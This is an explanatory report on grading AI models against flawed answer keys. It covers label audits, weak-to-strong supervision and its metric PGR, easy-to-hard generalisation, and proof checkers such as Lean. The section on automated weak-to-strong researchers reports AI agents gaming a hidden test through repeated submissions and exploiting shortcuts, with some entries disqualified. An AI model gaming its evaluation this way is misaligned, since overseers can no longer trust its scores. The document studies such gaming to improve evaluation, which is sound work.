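For 1,428 of the ImageNet images, most of the workers agreed that the model's suggested label was correct. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 classifiers on these images alone. The more complex models tended to do better on the original, wrong labels and worse on the corrected ones. NASNet, a large network, ranked first on the original labels and 29th on the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 went from last to first.

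| | Matches the wrong label (m) | Gives the corrected label (r) |
|---|---|---|
| NASNet | 19.6% | 66.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% |

Shared systematic errors would produce this pattern. If the wrong labels were random slips, a classifier with 1,000 classes would match about one in a thousand of them. NASNet matched one in five, so many of the errors must be predictable from the image. NASNet also matched more of the wrong labels and fewer of the corrected ones than the smaller network did, as one would expect of a model that has become better at predicting what the labellers would write. A model that was simply better at recognising objects should do the opposite. Since a model can't give both answers to the same image, NASNet's extra 13 points of matches with the wrong labels account for most of its 16-point deficit on the corrected ones.

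The size of the effect is much less certain than its direction. Each corrected label was the top suggestion of the ResNet-50 that did the flagging, so classifiers that resemble it have an advantage. The results suggest that this mattered. The 34 classifiers came from two libraries, PyTorch and Keras, and PyTorch's versions took the first twelve places on corrected labels. PyTorch's ResNet-50 ranked second and Keras's ranked 28th, although both are the same kind and size of network. AlexNet, an old and weak classifier, came last, so low capacity did not guarantee a high rank. Within PyTorch's ResNet family, larger networks matched more of the wrong labels, but most of the change came between the 18-layer and 34-layer versions. A second experiment, on the CIFAR-10 dataset, showed the same trend but had only 18 images with corrected labels.

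Northcutt and colleagues also do not determine the cause. The larger networks may have learned errors in their training labels, or developers may have tuned them on the faulty test labels. The networks may also have been more sensitive to the change in labels itself.

Correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking on the full ImageNet test, because images with a clear correction made up only 2.9% of it. By the formula, their wrong labels lowered NASNet's score by 1.4 points and ResNet-18's by 2.2. Correcting them therefore gains ResNet-18 only 0.8 points on NASNet, which isn't enough to overturn NASNet's large lead. Models with closer scores can switch places more easily. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if images with a clear correction made up 9% of the test. On a hard set with 30% wrong labels, the same behaviour on mislabelled images would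 affect the ranking far more.

They suggest keeping a secret set of mislabelled items with their correct labels, to detect models that have adapted to a test's errors. This set is probably the most useful by-product of an audit for an evaluator who suspects imitation, because the evaluator can then measure *m* and *r* for every new student without further grading.

### Language models as auditors

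Expert time is expensive, so recent audits use language models to choose which labels to recheck. Nahum and colleagues took 160 examples from each of four datasets that test factual consistency. They gave two large language models, GPT-4 and PaLM 2, four differently worded prompts and combined the answers. Where the combined answer differed from the original label, two of the researchers judged the example independently. They saw the examples in random order without either label, then discussed the ones they disagreed on.

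The models disagreed with 18% to 39% of the labels, depending on the dataset, and the experts found errors in 6% to 21% of them. The models were therefore right in slightly under half of the disputes. When they gave their answer a probability above 95%, they were right in more than two thirds. A model's confident disagreement is a good reason to check a label, but not enough to justify changing it without a check.

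Correcting the test labels changed the ranking of nine models. GPT-4 moved from third to first, with its accuracy rising from 73% to 83%. DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model, fell from second to eighth, with its accuracy dropping from 76% to 73%. The researchers had trained it on other examples from the same datasets, with their original labels. About 13% of the test labels were wrong. By the formula above, DeBERTa-v3 must have repeated roughly 60% of the wrong labels, while GPT-4 repeated little more than 10%.

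A student trained on a supervisor's labels is in the same situation, and the study suggests a plausible mechanism. The original annotators used the label "inconsistent" too often. Among the examples whose labels were corrected, 58% of the texts were in fact consistent, but DeBERTa-v3 labeled only 36% consistent, almost the same rate as on the other examples. It seems to have learned how often the annotators chose "consistent" and applied that rate even to the examples they had mislabeled.

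GPT-4's rise in the ranking calls for more caution. Because there were only two possible labels, every correction changed the key to the answer that GPT-4 and PaLM 2 had both given, and those two models climbed two and three places. Experts who did not know the models' answers supported the corrections. But they never saw the examples on which the models agreed with the key, so any errors there still count in the models' favour. Language models that took no part in the flagging improved by similar amounts, which suggests that most of the gain is real, although this evidence is weaker because language models tend to make the same mistakes.

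Stanford HAI's news article *Squashing 'Fantastic Bugs'* (2025) describes how Sanmi Koyejo, Sang Truong and colleagues looked for flawed test questions in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025). They used statistics from educational testing theory to flag questions that an unusually large number of models got wrong. A language model then assessed the flagged questions and explained what might be wrong with them before people reviewed them. Across nine benchmarks, 84% of the flagged questions had real flaws. Some of these flaws were in the scoring rather than the answer. For example, one benchmark accepted only "$5" and rejected "$5.00" and "5 dollars". After one benchmark was revised, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest among the models to second place.

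That is a large change, and a precision of 84% would save reviewers a lot of time. But precision doesn't measure how many flawed questions the method missed. The method is most likely to miss questions with shared errors, because models that have learned the wrong answer are marked correct and the question looks normal.

Language models are also poor at noticing when a problem is flawed. The Decoder's *New math benchmark reveals AI models confidently solve problems* describes SOOHAK, a test by 64 mathematicians that includes 99 problems with contradictions or missing assumptions. No model identified the flaw in even half of these problems, and Qwen3 models did so in less than 3%. Increasing model size and reasoning length improved models' ability to solve sound problems much more reliably than their ability to detect flawed ones. An AI review that raises no objection is therefore weak evidence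 that a problem is sound.

By May, Epoch AI's AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems. The corrected version addressed errors in 42%. The second figure may include less serious errors, but an evaluator who had corrected only the problems flagged by May would probably have left some errors in place.

### Why rechecking only the misses inflates the score

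Developers have an obvious reason to check the test labels when their student model disagrees with them, but nobody has a similar reason to check when it agrees. An audit that covers only the disagreements can raise the student's score but never lower it, because the student keeps credit for any errors it shares with the labels.

Suppose that an evaluator obtains a perfect gold label for every problem on which student and supervisor disagree, and leaves the rest of the key alone. The student then gets a mark for each right answer and for each shared error:

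corrected score = true accuracy + rate of shared errors

The previous example of two students on 1,000 problems, with a supervisor who is right on 70% of them, shows how much this matters.

| | Student A | Student B at best | Student B at worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score against the original key | 68% | 95% | 95% |
| Score after rechecking the disagreements | 96.5% | 100% | 95% |
| True accuracy | 95% | 75% | 65% |

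The recheck almost completely corrects the score of Student A, which shares few errors with the supervisor. Student B at its best gets a perfect score despite being wrong on a quarter of the problems, and it still ranks above A.

This inflation does not affect a comparison between a student and its own supervisor, which depends only on their disagreements, but it distorts a comparison between two students that share different numbers of errors with the key. In that case, the evaluator should regrade the problems on which the two students differ, whichever student's answer matches the key.

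Northcutt and colleagues measured how much their selective check had missed. Experts reviewed 1,000 ImageNet images that the check had not flagged, one from each class, and found a problem with the label in 16% of them. Unflagged images made up 89% of the test, so this added about 14 points to the original 6% estimate of label problems, bringing it to about 20%. Most of the label problems were therefore in images the check had not flagged. More than half of the additional cases were images that fit two labels equally well, so the share of labels that were plainly wrong rose by less.

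*UGMathBench* (2025) reports a milder case in its test of undergraduate mathematics, which has three randomised versions of each problem. It examined 100 problems on which OpenAI's o1-mini had failed at least one version, found 19 defective versions among the 300 (6.3%), and estimated a rate of 2.7% for the whole test. The lower figure appears to assume that the problems o1-mini solved in every version were sound. This is reasonable for the defects it looked for, such as references to undefined variables, since it reports that no model can solve those problems, but not for wrong answers in the key, which o1-mini could have matched.

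Evaluators can correct for this by also grading a random sample of the agreements. Student A agrees with the supervisor on 680 problems, and both are wrong on 15 of them, so a sample of 100 would contain about 2 shared errors. Student B at its best agrees with the supervisor on 950 problems, and both are wrong on 250, so a sample of 100 would contain about 26. If *d* is the disagreement rate, *p* the share of disagreements on which the student is right and *a* the share of agreements that are right, the student's true accuracy is (1 − *d*)*a* + *dp*. An evaluator can estimate *p* and *a* by grading a few hundred problems.

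### Warning signs

Some patterns in the scores justify an audit before anyone has looked at a label. Each of them also has innocent explanations.

| Pattern | How wrong labels could cause it | Innocent explanations | What to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores stall below 100% | The best students give right answers that the key rejects | The remaining problems are very hard, or the scoring program rejects equivalent answers | Regrade problems that the best students miss, and some that they get right |
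| Strong models agree with each other against the key | The models are right | The models learned the same mistake from similar training data | Ask an expert who has seen neither answer |
| Accuracy falls as students improve on other tests | Better students correct more of the supervisor's errors | The newer students generalise badly to these problems, or write answers in a format that the scorer can't read | See whether the fall persists on problems with gold labels |

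A stall is the weakest of these signs. According to The Decoder, 124 of the 340 research-level problems in SOOHAK's main set were not solved by any model, but the difficulty of graduate-level mathematics can explain that without errors in the key. The level at which scores stall is more informative. If an audit has found that 8% of the labels are wrong and several strong students level off near 92%, the key is a likely cause.

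An imitator triggers none of these warnings, because its score rises smoothly towards 100% as it learns to reproduce the supervisor's labels, including the wrong ones. The evaluator should therefore also look for scores that are too high. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a student that scores 97% must have matched wrong labels on at least 7% of the problems.

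## Withholding known answers from a weak supervisor

An evaluator can study how students outperform their supervisors by using a task that already has gold labels and keeping those labels from the student. The student learns from a supervisor that makes mistakes, as it would on a task nobody can grade, and the evaluator then scores it on gold labels. Most experiments on this problem follow the same five steps:

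1. Choose a task with gold labels and split the problems into training and test sets.
2. Make a supervisor that errs, usually by training a small language model on gold labels for part of the training set.
3. Have the supervisor label the rest of the training set, and train the student on those labels only.
4. Train another copy of the student's model on gold labels, to estimate the best score it could have reached. This copy is the *ceiling*.
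5. Score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling on the gold labels of the test set.

EleutherAI, a research group that works with open models, repeated the experiment with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters (Qwen1.5) and a student of 8 billion (Llama 3). It used four separate sets of problems:

| Set | Labels | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor training | Gold | Train the supervisor |
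| Student training | Supervisor | Train the student |
| Validation | Supervisor | Decide when to stop training the student |
| Test | Gold | Score all the models |

The validation set has supervisor labels because a developer training a student on a task without gold labels would have nothing better for deciding when to stop training. If the experimenter validated with gold labels, the student would benefit from information that a real developer lacks.

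### Performance gap recovered

The usual measure of success is the *performance gap recovered* (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it is as good as if it had trained on gold labels. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter student, Qwen-14B, separately on labels from two supervisors, GPT-2 (a small language model from 2019) and the more capable Qwen-1.8B. The tasks were yes-or-no versions of three question-answering datasets.

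| Dataset | Supervisor | Supervisor's accuracy | Student's accuracy | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46.0% |
| SciQ | Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 44.8% |
| BoolQ | GPT-2 | 64.9% | 65.9% | 89.9% | 3.9% |
| BoolQ | Qwen-1.8B | 78.9% | 80.9% | 89.9% | 17.6% |
| CosmosQA | GPT-2 | 67.2% | 72.0% | 89.7% | 21.4% |
| CosmosQA | Qwen-1.8B | 79.1% | 81.4% | 89.7% | 21.2% |

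In the first row, the student gained 13.2 points out of a possible 28.7, which is 46%. In the second, it gained only 4.3 points but had a similar PGR, because the better supervisor left less room for improvement. A small gap also makes PGR less precise. A one-point error in the student's accuracy changes the PGR by 3.5 points in the first row and by more than 10 in the second. EleutherAI had to leave out four of its 25 datasets because supervisor, student and ceiling all scored almost perfectly, so there was no gap to recover.

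Ranking students by PGR can also put the less accurate one first. In an image-classification experiment, Burns and colleagues used AlexNet, an old network with 56.6% accuracy, to supervise two newer ones. The better network reached 64.2% accuracy with a PGR of 41.5%, while the other reached 60.7% with a PGR of 57.8%. The better network had the lower PGR because its ceiling was much higher. An evaluator should therefore report the supervisor, student and ceiling accuracies alongside the ratio.

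PGR loses its meaning if the test set carries supervisor labels. The supervisor then scores 100%, so no student can have a positive gain, and the ceiling's gain is negative too. Dividing one by the other leaves

PGR on supervisor labels = student's disagreement rate / ceiling's disagreement rate

When the supervisor labels the test, PGR measures how often the student differs from the supervisor, whether or not it is right to. If GPT-2 had labelled the SciQ test, and the ceiling's errors were independent of GPT-2's, the ceiling would disagree with GPT-2's labels on 37% of the problems. A student that always answered correctly would disagree on 35% and get a PGR of 95%, while one that flipped a coin would disagree on 50% and get 134%.

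### The experiments of 2023

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, which newer models have long overtaken, but their study is still the reference for this design. The largest models took about ten million times as much computing to train as the smallest. They tested them on three kinds of task:

- 22 language datasets, on topics such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, which they turned into yes-or-no questions with equal numbers of each answer.
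- Chess puzzles, in which the model has to give the best next move.
- Reward modelling, in which the model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Developers use such predictions to train chatbots.

Students outperformed their supervisors in almost every combination of task and model size, but the share of the gap they recovered varied a lot.

| Task | PGR with ordinary training | As the student gets larger |
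|---|---|---|
| Language datasets (median) | More than 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often more than 50% for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, and up to more than 40% when student and supervisor are close in size | Falls |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, and almost never more than 20% | Stays low |

A wider gap between student and supervisor seemed to help on the language datasets, but it hurt on chess, so a trend measured on one kind of task is weak evidence about another. EleutherAI's replication supports the basic result for language, with a positive PGR on all 21 of the datasets that had a gap to recover, but it did not cover chess or reward modelling.

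A student can have a positive PGR even if the training did not help, because it may already have been better than its supervisor. Some of the large chess students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any training on puzzles. The GPT-4 models had already seen chess games, so they were a strong baseline even without that training. An evaluator should therefore also score the student before training.

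#### Which answers the student copied

When problems have both gold and supervisor labels, researchers can also check how often a student repeats its supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues measured how often students agreed with the supervisor, separately for the problems it got right and the problems it got wrong. On yes-or-no questions, the rate of agreement on the problems it got wrong is the share of the supervisor's errors that the student repeats.

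Suppose a supervisor is right on 70% of the problems and the ceiling is 90%. Two students agree with the supervisor equally often when it is right, but one repeats 60% of the supervisor's errors and the other repeats 30%.

| | Student that repeats 60% | Student that repeats 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement where the supervisor is right | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement where the supervisor is wrong | 60% | 30% |
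| Agreement score | 81% | 72% |
| True accuracy | 75% | 84% |
| PGR | 25% | 70% |

The second student is 9 points more accurate, although its agreement score is 9 points lower.

Burns and colleagues' results with ordinary training were closer to the first column. On all three kinds of task, agreement with the supervisor was high and often noticeably above the supervisor's accuracy, so the students had learned some of its errors. Larger students repeated fewer of the errors, although they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that it may be hard for one pretrained model to fit another's mistakes from limited data. When they made imitation trivial by writing the supervisor's answer into each question, the average PGR fell from about 20% to almost exactly zero.

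They also tried to discourage imitation by changing the training target. Instead of the supervisor's label alone, the student trained on a blend:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own current answer

The weight α rose during training to 0.75 for the largest students. This *confidence loss* lets a student keep a high-confidence answer that differs from the supervisor's. On the language datasets, it raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest supervisor and largest student, mainly because the student repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors. In a few settings, the student's agreement with its supervisor fell below its true accuracy.

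Later results with the same technique are less impressive. In EleutherAI's replication it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, but the average improvement could have been due to chance (p = 0.135). Lang and colleagues found that, with GPT-2 as supervisor, it raised the PGR on SciQ from 46% to 61% but lowered it on BoolQ from 4% to −11%, so the student ended up worse than GPT-2. The technique reinforces the student's existing predictions, so it presumably works best where those are mostly right. Both later studies used students much smaller than GPT-4, and Burns and colleagues had found little benefit when student and supervisor were close in size.

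#### Choosing when to stop

Gold labels can improve a student's score even if nobody trains on them. A student may first learn the task and then the supervisor's errors, so its true accuracy rises and then falls during training. An experimenter who watches the gold score can stop training at the peak.

Burns and colleagues found that, on the language datasets, stopping at the best gold score gave a PGR 15 percentage points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than stopping at the best score on supervisor labels. On reward modelling, the gain over training to the end was about 5 points. Part of the gain is luck, since the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high. The researchers call the procedure cheating and use it only to show how much imitating the supervisor's errors lowers performance.

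The 10 points came from a single decision per student. Experimenters make many other decisions, such as how fast to train and which method to keep, and each can pass information from the gold labels to the student in the same way. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against gold labels many times during development. To limit this effect, they held out GPT-4 and about half of the language datasets until the end.

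### When the hidden answers are human preferences

In the reward-modelling task, Burns and colleagues treated human labellers' preferences between replies as the ground truth, although there were no gold labels for which reply was actually better. The supervisor was a small model trained on these preferences, and the ceiling was a large model trained on them.

This key can show that a student predicts human preferences better than the small model does, but not that it judges replies better than the labellers do. If the labellers preferred the worse reply in a quarter of the comparisons, perhaps because it sounded more confident, a flawless judge would score 75%. A model that had learned their bias towards confident prose could score higher, and would also set a higher ceiling.

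A low PGR on this task is therefore ambiguous. The students may have failed to learn what people value, or some of the gap may be labeller habits that a good judge would not reproduce. Burns and colleagues take the low PGR as a warning that ordinary training on human feedback will scale poorly to models that surpass people. They may well be right, but the test could not have detected a student that had surpassed people.

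Whether the hidden labels can serve as gold depends on whose judgement they record. Human labels are often good enough when one model supervises another, but they are the supervisor's own labels when the question is whether a model has surpassed its human supervisors.

### Training on easy problems and testing on hard ones

A supervisor that makes mistakes on hard problems could instead label only the easy ones. The student then has hardly any errors to imitate, so a low score on hard problems with gold labels means it has failed to generalise. Researchers call this setup *easy-to-hard generalisation*. It suits fields where people can reliably answer school-level questions but not research-level ones.

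Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested it on school science, general-knowledge and mathematics questions, and on high-school and college questions in science, mathematics and computing. They defined difficulty mainly by human measures such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Their main model, Llama-2-70b, saw at most ten worked examples in its prompt, or trained on 160. They compared three versions of it on hard questions and calculated the *supervision gap recovered* (SGR):

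SGR = (trained on easy − untrained) / (trained on hard − untrained)

Unlike PGR, SGR uses the untrained model as its baseline, so a student gets no credit for what it could do before training. With examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% on every human measure of difficulty, but it fell when the gap in difficulty between training and test was very wide. On college questions, it was 74% with eighth-grade examples and 57% with third-grade examples.

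Hase and colleagues also simulated labelling errors, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. On the high-school and college questions, training on easy problems gave better results on hard ones than training on hard problems did, once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. They cite a test of graduate-level science on which experts reach at most 72%, so a 20% error rate for hard labels is realistic.

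SGR can be high even when the improvement is small. If training on hard problems raises accuracy from 40% to 42% and training on easy ones raises it to 41.5%, SGR is 75%, but the easy training added only 1.5 points. With only ten examples in the prompt, the hard training may not have taught the model much either. Hase and colleagues think the examples mostly draw out knowledge the model already has, which would explain why their difficulty matters so little.

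Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, got more pessimistic results with a finer measure. They collected the answers of more than 4,000 language models to each of six datasets and estimated how difficult each question was for models, using a standard formula from educational testing. It gives the probability that a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly:

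P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

They then sorted each dataset into ten equal groups by difficulty, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the others. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to their training group. As the gap widened, the gains shrank and sometimes became losses compared with the untrained model. On MMLU-Pro, a dataset of broad academic questions, the benefit of training on the easiest group faded quickly and was gone by about the middle of the difficulty range. The same general pattern held for seven models with between 1 and 14 billion parameters. It also fits Burns and colleagues' finding that training on easy chess puzzles did not help with the hardest ones.

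Part of the disagreement is about what "hard" means. Kordi and colleagues found that human measures of difficulty mostly predicted difficulty for models poorly. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. So a test that is hard for people may include many problems that are easy for the student, which makes generalisation look better.

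Measuring difficulty by the models' own scores has the opposite weakness of making mislabelled questions look hard. These questions would collect in the hardest groups, where they would spoil the training data and make students appear to have failed to generalise. Finding out how much this affected the results would require regrading a sample of the hardest questions, which an evaluator who copies the method should do first.

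The form of supervision also matters. In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained a separate model to evaluate solutions to easy problems, then used it to choose among a student's answers to harder ones or to reward the student during training. Kordi and colleagues report that, in this study, such evaluators could generalise to harder problems even where models trained to give the answers did not.

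In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2024) compared training on faulty solutions to hard mathematics problems with training on better solutions to easier parts of the same problems. Students trained on hard problems with 90% wrong final answers still scored about 11 points higher on MATH, a set of competition problems, than students trained on easier parts with 10% wrong answers. Hase and colleagues found that noisy hard labels could be worse than cleaner easy ones, but their labels were single answers, whereas these were full solutions, in which most steps can be right even if the final answer is wrong. When two supervisors both got about 90% of the final answers wrong, the one with more faulty steps produced a student that scored 12 points lower on MATH. An evaluator who reports a supervisor's error rate should therefore say whether it counts final answers or steps.

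All these studies needed gold labels for the hard test problems. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that they could therefore test only questions people have already answered reliably, and that their results may not extend to unsolved scientific questions.

### Automated researchers and a hidden test set

In 2026, Anthropic used the design to test whether AI agents could do research on it. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes how nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each proposed training methods, ran experiments and shared their findings with the others. The agents worked with a supervisor of 0.5 billion parameters and a student of 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was preferred. The agents could not see the gold labels, but they could send predictions to a server that returned a PGR.

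Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of combined work and at a cost of about $18,000. Their student was almost as good as one trained on the hidden labels. Those labels were again preferences, so the result doesn't show that the student was a better judge than the people or models whose preferences the labels recorded.

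The researchers next applied two of the agents' methods to other tasks, changing the settings but not the methods. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, with the code result about twice that of the human-tuned methods. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, with the company's own training system, brought no statistically significant improvement, and Wen and colleagues put the gain at half a point. They say the method in that trial had scored 0.78 on the chat task, although the company's summary calls it the most effective. The trial is limited evidence either way, because it covered one method with a simple way of scoring answers.

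The drop from 0.97 to 0.47 and then to no clear gain is roughly what one would expect if the agents had partly adapted to their test. They could submit predictions as often as they liked, which Wen and colleagues concede made the test set in effect a validation set. An agent could keep whatever scored well by chance, and repeated scores revealed information about the hidden labels. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught exploiting the setup.

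Chance alone can produce a large measured PGR if enough methods are tried. Suppose a test has 1,000 problems, the supervisor is right on 70% and the ceiling on 90%. A student with a true accuracy of 75% has a PGR of 25%, and its measured accuracy will typically be off by about 1.4 points. If someone tries 100 equally good methods and keeps the best score, that score will be about 3.4 points too high on average, as long as the students' errors are independent. This raises the measured PGR to about 42% without any improvement in the student. Similar students make similar errors, so the real effect would be smaller.

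Luck of this kind can't explain most of the difference between 0.23 and 0.97, and the 0.94 on mathematics suggests that the best method was a real advance. But the agents had far more attempts than the researchers who tuned the earlier methods, so the difference is weaker evidence of the quality of the ideas than it seems. The results on other tasks are better evidence.

Some agents also found patterns in the data that revealed the answers. In mathematics, the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so a student could do well without learning anything from the supervisor. These shortcuts also worked on the harder test problems because those had the same pattern. Wen and colleagues had balanced right and wrong code samples at each level of difficulty to prevent one such shortcut, but did not foresee the ones the agents found.

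### Guarding the gold labels

The score of a student on gold labels is only good evidence if those labels had no influence on how anyone trained or chose it. The experiments suggest six rules:

1. **Split the problems before training anything.** Problems that share a question or passage should go into the same set, as Burns and colleagues arranged. Otherwise the answer to one may reveal the answer to another.
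2. **Develop the method without the test labels.** This includes deciding when to stop. Gold labels from *other* tasks are acceptable if the evaluator reports them, because a real developer could have them too. Lang and colleagues, for example, used a different dataset's gold labels to train their student to recognise which questions it could answer.
3. **Reserve whole datasets and at least one model.** New problems from a familiar dataset have the same shortcuts as the old ones. Wen and colleagues recommend testing on entirely new datasets for this reason.
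4. **Score the final test once.** A limit on submissions is not enough by itself. Wen and colleagues found that it suppressed the abuses only when it was as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work.
5. **Try to pass the test without the supervisor.** The untrained student and a few crude rules, such as always choosing the most common answer, show how much of the score needs no supervision.
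6. **Check whether the student already knows the key.** Withholding labels during the experiment does nothing about labels the student saw in earlier training.

The last rule has become harder to satisfy. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes a test that asked the language model Kimi K3.1 Pro to write musical harmony. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave four vocal ranges that the hidden grading program checked but the instructions never mentioned. This is strong evidence that material from the hidden test had reached its training data. Another check is to make small changes to the tasks' requirements or starting code. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of one set of tasks in their original form and 62.5% after such changes. That drop is weaker evidence, since the changes may also have made some tasks harder.

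Leaked answers can make a student seem to have overcome its weak supervisor's errors when it has only remembered the published answers. They may also raise the ceiling, so their net effect on PGR is unpredictable. Problems written after the student's training data was collected avoid this, provided their answers also stay off any server the developers can query.

EleutherAI found that no change to the training helped consistently across tasks, and concluded that developers will need a validation set with labels more reliable than ordinary human supervision. But labels used to choose a method can no longer give an unbiased score for it, so a developer with few gold labels has to divide them between choosing a method and testing it. With 1,000 gold labels, a developer could use 300 to choose a method and keep 700 for a single final test, which would measure an accuracy of 80% to within about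 three points.

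## Grading by proof checkers, tests, games and recorded outcomes

An evaluator can withhold an answer only if somebody already has it. To grade a student on problems its supervisor gets wrong, the evaluator needs labels from a source that can be less capable than the student. Such labels exist where checking an answer is much easier than finding it, as with a formal proof, or where the outcome shows whether the answer was right, as with a chess game. A *verifier* is a mechanical procedure that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker or a set of software tests.

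*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways to train models with less human feedback. It notes that execution results, acceptance by a formal checker and game outcomes may still depend on references, rules and environments that people created. A mistake in creating these affects every answer the verifier grades.

| Source of the label | What it checks | What the evaluator has to assume |
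|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Every step follows from the axioms | The formal statement means the same as the original problem |
| Unit tests | A program gives the expected output on chosen inputs | The expected outputs are right and the inputs cover the cases that matter |
| Game result | The player won under the rules | The opponents were varied enough, and the games numerous enough, to measure skill |
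| Later event | The prediction came true | Nobody's decision changed the event or kept it off the record |
| Recorded fact | The answer matches the record | The record is accurate and the student has not seen it |

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematics. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of a theorem in Lean, someone else supplies a proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step is valid. This check doesn't require understanding why the proof works, so the kernel can reliably check a proof that none of the people using it could have found.

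That verdict covers only the formal statement. The clerk from the leap-year example might define a leap year in Lean as any year divisible by four. Since 1900 = 4 × 475, Lean would then accept a valid proof that 1900 is a leap year, even though the definition is wrong.

Real problems have the same weakness. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) describes an earlier project in which an AI agent worked on 353 formal statements based on questions posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. The agent settled nine statements, covering seven problems, and all nine proofs were valid, but it unambiguously resolved only four of the problems. One of the others concerns the "density" of a set, a term with several definitions. The agent disproved the claim under one definition and proved it under another, and a third version remains open. For the last two problems, it settled only some of the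 parts or a variant of the question.

A student may also try to cheat the checker. Epoch AI grades proofs with Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean. It compares the submission with a trusted copy of the statement and of every definition the statement uses, so a student can't prove something easier or redefine a term. It rejects extra axioms, including the one Lean adds when a proof uses the placeholder `sorry` for a missing step. It then checks the whole proof with a fresh kernel that the student can't access. The evaluator still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment they run in, but these are the same for every problem, so they are much easier to scrutinise than thousands of separate labels.

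#### The written proof may be a different one

AI developers often publish a proof in ordinary mathematical prose together with a Lean version that a model has translated from it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, show why the Lean version may be no evidence for the prose. They gave ChatGPT a faulty proof that

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1

is never negative when x is at least −1. The claim is true, but the proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the faulty version gives −1, while p(0) is 1. When they asked the chatbot to write this argument in Lean, it used the right factors and returned a valid proof. A grader who relied on the Lean check would have marked the faulty argument correct.

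Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches between the written proof and the Lean code in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that they do not. One lemma in the paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a different argument. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

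If so, the student still deserves credit for settling the question, but not yet for the written argument. A mathematician who wants to reuse a lemma from the paper has to check that lemma separately. Bastounis and colleagues also prove that removing the ambiguities from mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve. This is a worst-case result, and an expert can still compare a short theorem statement with its Lean version, which is the comparison that matters most for grading answers.

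### Open problems as a test

A proof checker lets an evaluator set problems whose answers nobody knows. These problems have no answer key that could contain the supervisor's errors, and no published solution that the student could have memorised.

Epoch AI took this approach in September 2026. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who maintains a catalogue of Erdős problems, chose the most interesting and difficult of the 652 still unsolved. The test has 68 formal statements, which a model must prove or disprove in Lean. Fifty came from an existing library, and an AI system drafted the other 18, and Bloom reviewed them. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) warned that some errors might remain in the drafted statements.

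Five models each had one attempt at each problem, with no internet access and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, solved two problems, a score of 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and changes to the setup. Across all its attempts, the model solved five problems at least once.

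| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproof | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproof | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proof | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proof | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Every solution to the three additional problems cost more than $300, so the official limit would have ruled them out. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run. A score on open problems therefore means little unless it is reported with the budget and the number of attempts.

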